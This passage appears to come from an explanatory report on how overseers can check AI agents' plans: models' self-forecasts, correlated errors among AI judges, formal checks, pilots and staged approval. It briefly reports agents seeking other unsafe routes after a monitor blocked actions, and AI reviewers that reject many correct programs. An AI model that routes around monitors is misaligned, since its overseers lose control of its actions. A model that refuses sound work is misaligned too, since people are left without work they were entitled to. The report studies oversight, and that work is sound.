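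Estimates made during the work were little better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% after a quarter of the work to 17% after three quarters, which was below its real success rate. But its confidence fell slightly further, on average, in successful runs than in failed ones. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped would therefore have ended many of the successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checks.

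### Asking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs brought all three models' predictions closer to their real success rates. For GPT, however, it lowered the estimates almost equally for good patches (11 percentage points) and bad ones (12 points), so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. A simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking prompt.

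Searching for bugs may have helped the other two models tell bad patches from good ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Chance could explain either difference (*p* = 0.09 and *p* = 0.18). One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website show a new identifier for its books. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

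A bug-seeking review cost $0.52 on average and an ordinary one $0.23. Both are cheap compared with an engineer's time, but an overseer who only wants better calibration could spend less by keeping a record of past predictions and results. These three models are about a year old, so an overseer would need a record for the model in use.

### When several reviewers agree

Before starting work, the three models all made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Nearly all of the agreements must have been predictions of success, because Gemini predicted success almost every time. Each model was predicting its own result, and each solved at least 22% of the tasks, so the 13% probably counts only cases where all three predictions were correct. The figure therefore looks worse than any single model's record, but an overseer who took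 the agreement as strong evidence would still have been badly misled.

With the bug-seeking prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. The prompt may not fully explain these results, because the reviews took place after the work instead of before it.

Agreement is weaker evidence when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that judged which of two replies was better. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

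*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and ten judges count as ten. If they always make the same errors, *ρ* is 1 and ten judges count as one. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their correlation was 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5.

Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

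The benefit of choosing models from different companies is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40).

Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. These tests were about the quality of replies, not the feasibility of plans, but any panel of similar models could share mistakes in the same way. An overseer may learn more from a second reviewer with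 different evidence, such as the result of a test run, than from another model reading the same proposal.

### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Human experts can also overrate a proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having 43 researchers each carry out a research idea about language models. The researchers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written their idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, wrote the other 24. Each researcher wrote a short paper about the results.

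Experts had rated the ideas before anyone tried them. Another group of 58 experts then rated the finished projects, also without knowing who had written the ideas. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
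| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, and lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, chance could explain the human ideas' final lead. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger, with *p*-values from 0.001 to 0.025.

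The early ratings of individual ideas barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. They rarely mentioned the missing comparisons, computing costs or experimental flaws that the later reviewers noticed.

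The researchers discovered some infeasible details only when they tried to carry out the plans. One AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist. Another needed information about speakers' social backgrounds that its chosen datasets did not contain. A third included a comparison method that could not work on models whose internals are private. The researchers were allowed to fix such details if they kept the main idea, and they made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas. The final ratings therefore apply to the ideas after these changes, and some of the plans would have failed as originally written.

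Experts had trouble judging published ideas as well as AI-written ones. When Wen and colleagues tested experts on published ideas, the experts did no better than guessing and were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

### One proposal, six checks

Overseers have other ways to test a proposal besides reading it. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes to move a clinic's 200,000 patient records to a new computer system between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. Its plan has five steps:

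1. Export the records from the old system.
2. Switch off the old system.
3. Import the records into the new system.
4. Compare the new records with those in the old system.
5. Delete the old records.

The plan sounds sensible, but it has several problems, and each check is suited to finding different ones.

| Check | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Step 4 needs the old system, which step 2 switches off | Anything missing from the written rules |
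| Simulation on copies of both systems | The new system cuts off long notes | Differences between the copies and the real clinic |
| Hostile second reviewer | The clinic has no way to recover if the import stops halfway | Facts that the reviewer doesn't know |
| Reference class | Most similar moves took longer than a weekend | The reasons for the delay |
| Small pilot | The import is too slow | Rare faults, and problems that appear only at full scale |
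| Staged approval | Receptionists can no longer see allergies that they had entered under "other" | Faults that appear only after the deletion |

A formal checker gives the most certain answer of these, but, as with LLM-Modulo, only about what the written description covers, and someone still has to write that description correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's PDDL problems were valid PDDL but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%, though both models are now old.

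Simple rules can still be useful because they take very little computation. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) added checks to a small model that answered questions by searching for several linked facts. One rule tested whether the answer appeared anywhere in the search results. Fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections, and reviews by a language model made only one. The study had just 47 runs, so it is only a hint that overseers should try simple rules first.

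A hostile reviewer can look for problems that no rule covers, but it may also invent some. It might claim that the law requires the clinic to print every record. The overseer can ask for a test with each objection. Jin and Chen (2026) propose this for software in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* When a model rejects a program and suggests a fix, their method runs both versions on the same tests to see whether the fix was needed.

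The clinic can use reference-class forecasting to anticipate delays whose causes nobody has thought of. If nine of twelve similar clinics needed more than a weekend, the overseer should doubt the schedule even if every step looks fine. But this method requires records of similar moves, which may be hard to find for a new kind of project.

### How much a pilot can tell

A pilot replaces some of the guesses with measurements. If the clinic takes six minutes to import 300 records, each record takes 1.2 seconds. At that speed, all 200,000 would take about 67 hours. The clinic is closed for only 62, so the agent's plan would fail even if every step worked.

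The chance that a pilot reveals a fault depends on how common the fault is. If a fault affects a share *f* of the records, a random sample of *n* records will include at least one affected record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the new system damages one record in 100, a pilot with 300 records has a 95% chance of including a damaged one. If it damages one in 10,000, the chance is only 3%, even though the full move would damage about 20 records. Choosing unusual records for the pilot, such as those with the longest notes, would help find faults that someone already suspects.

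### Approving one step at a time

Staged approval limits the harm from problems that the other checks missed. The clinic could copy the records to the new system and use both systems for two weeks. If receptionists noticed the missing allergies during that time, the clinic could still recover them. The overseer would approve the deletion, the only irreversible step, after seeing how the new system worked.

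Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, because their method cannot prevent cheating within a single step. However, an overseer who looks only at the next step may approve a series of sensible steps that never reach the goal.

Blocking bad steps does not guarantee a good result either. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, where a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they looked for other unsafe routes. This is one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their survey's main conclusions as very uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how many tasks succeed as well as how many bad actions the overseer stops.

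### What strict review costs

An overseer can avoid false acceptances by rejecting almost everything. Jin and Chen gave models both correct and faulty programs and asked whether each program met its written requirements. In one version, they asked only for a yes or no. In another, they also asked the model to explain any problem and fix it.

On one set of problems, the longer prompt reduced the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 4 to 0, but it raised the number of correct programs rejected from 43 to 120, or from 26.2% to 73.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, with false rejections rising from 26.2% to 36.0% and false acceptances falling from 2.4% to 0.6%. Across all five models in the study, about 48% of the mistaken rejections were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, and 14% on a requirement the task had never stated. As with the prompts about when robots should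 abstain, a rise in rejections does not by itself show that judgment has improved.

Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on the cost of each error and on how many proposals are bad. Let *q* be the share of bad proposals, *A* the fall in the false acceptance rate and *R* the rise in the false rejection rate. The stricter prompt is worthwhile only if a false acceptance costs more than

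(1 − *q*)*R* / (*qA*)

times as much as a false rejection. With GPT-4o's error rates and 20% bad proposals, a false acceptance would have to cost about 77 times as much. With 80% bad proposals, it would have to cost only about five times as much. The strict prompt might therefore make sense for deleting patient records, but not for choosing the colours of a website.

Strict review may be especially likely to reject good plans that look strange. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would not have predicted that it would help.

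An overseer who doesn't understand a proposal can sometimes test it on a small scale before approving or rejecting it. If the clinic's agent suggested an unfamiliar way to import the records twice as fast, the overseer could let it try 300 copied records first. The trial would take a few minutes and put no patient's records at risk. For a plan that can be carried out only once, such as building a bridge, the overseer can't run such a quick, safe trial and has to rely more on simulation and the record of similar projects.
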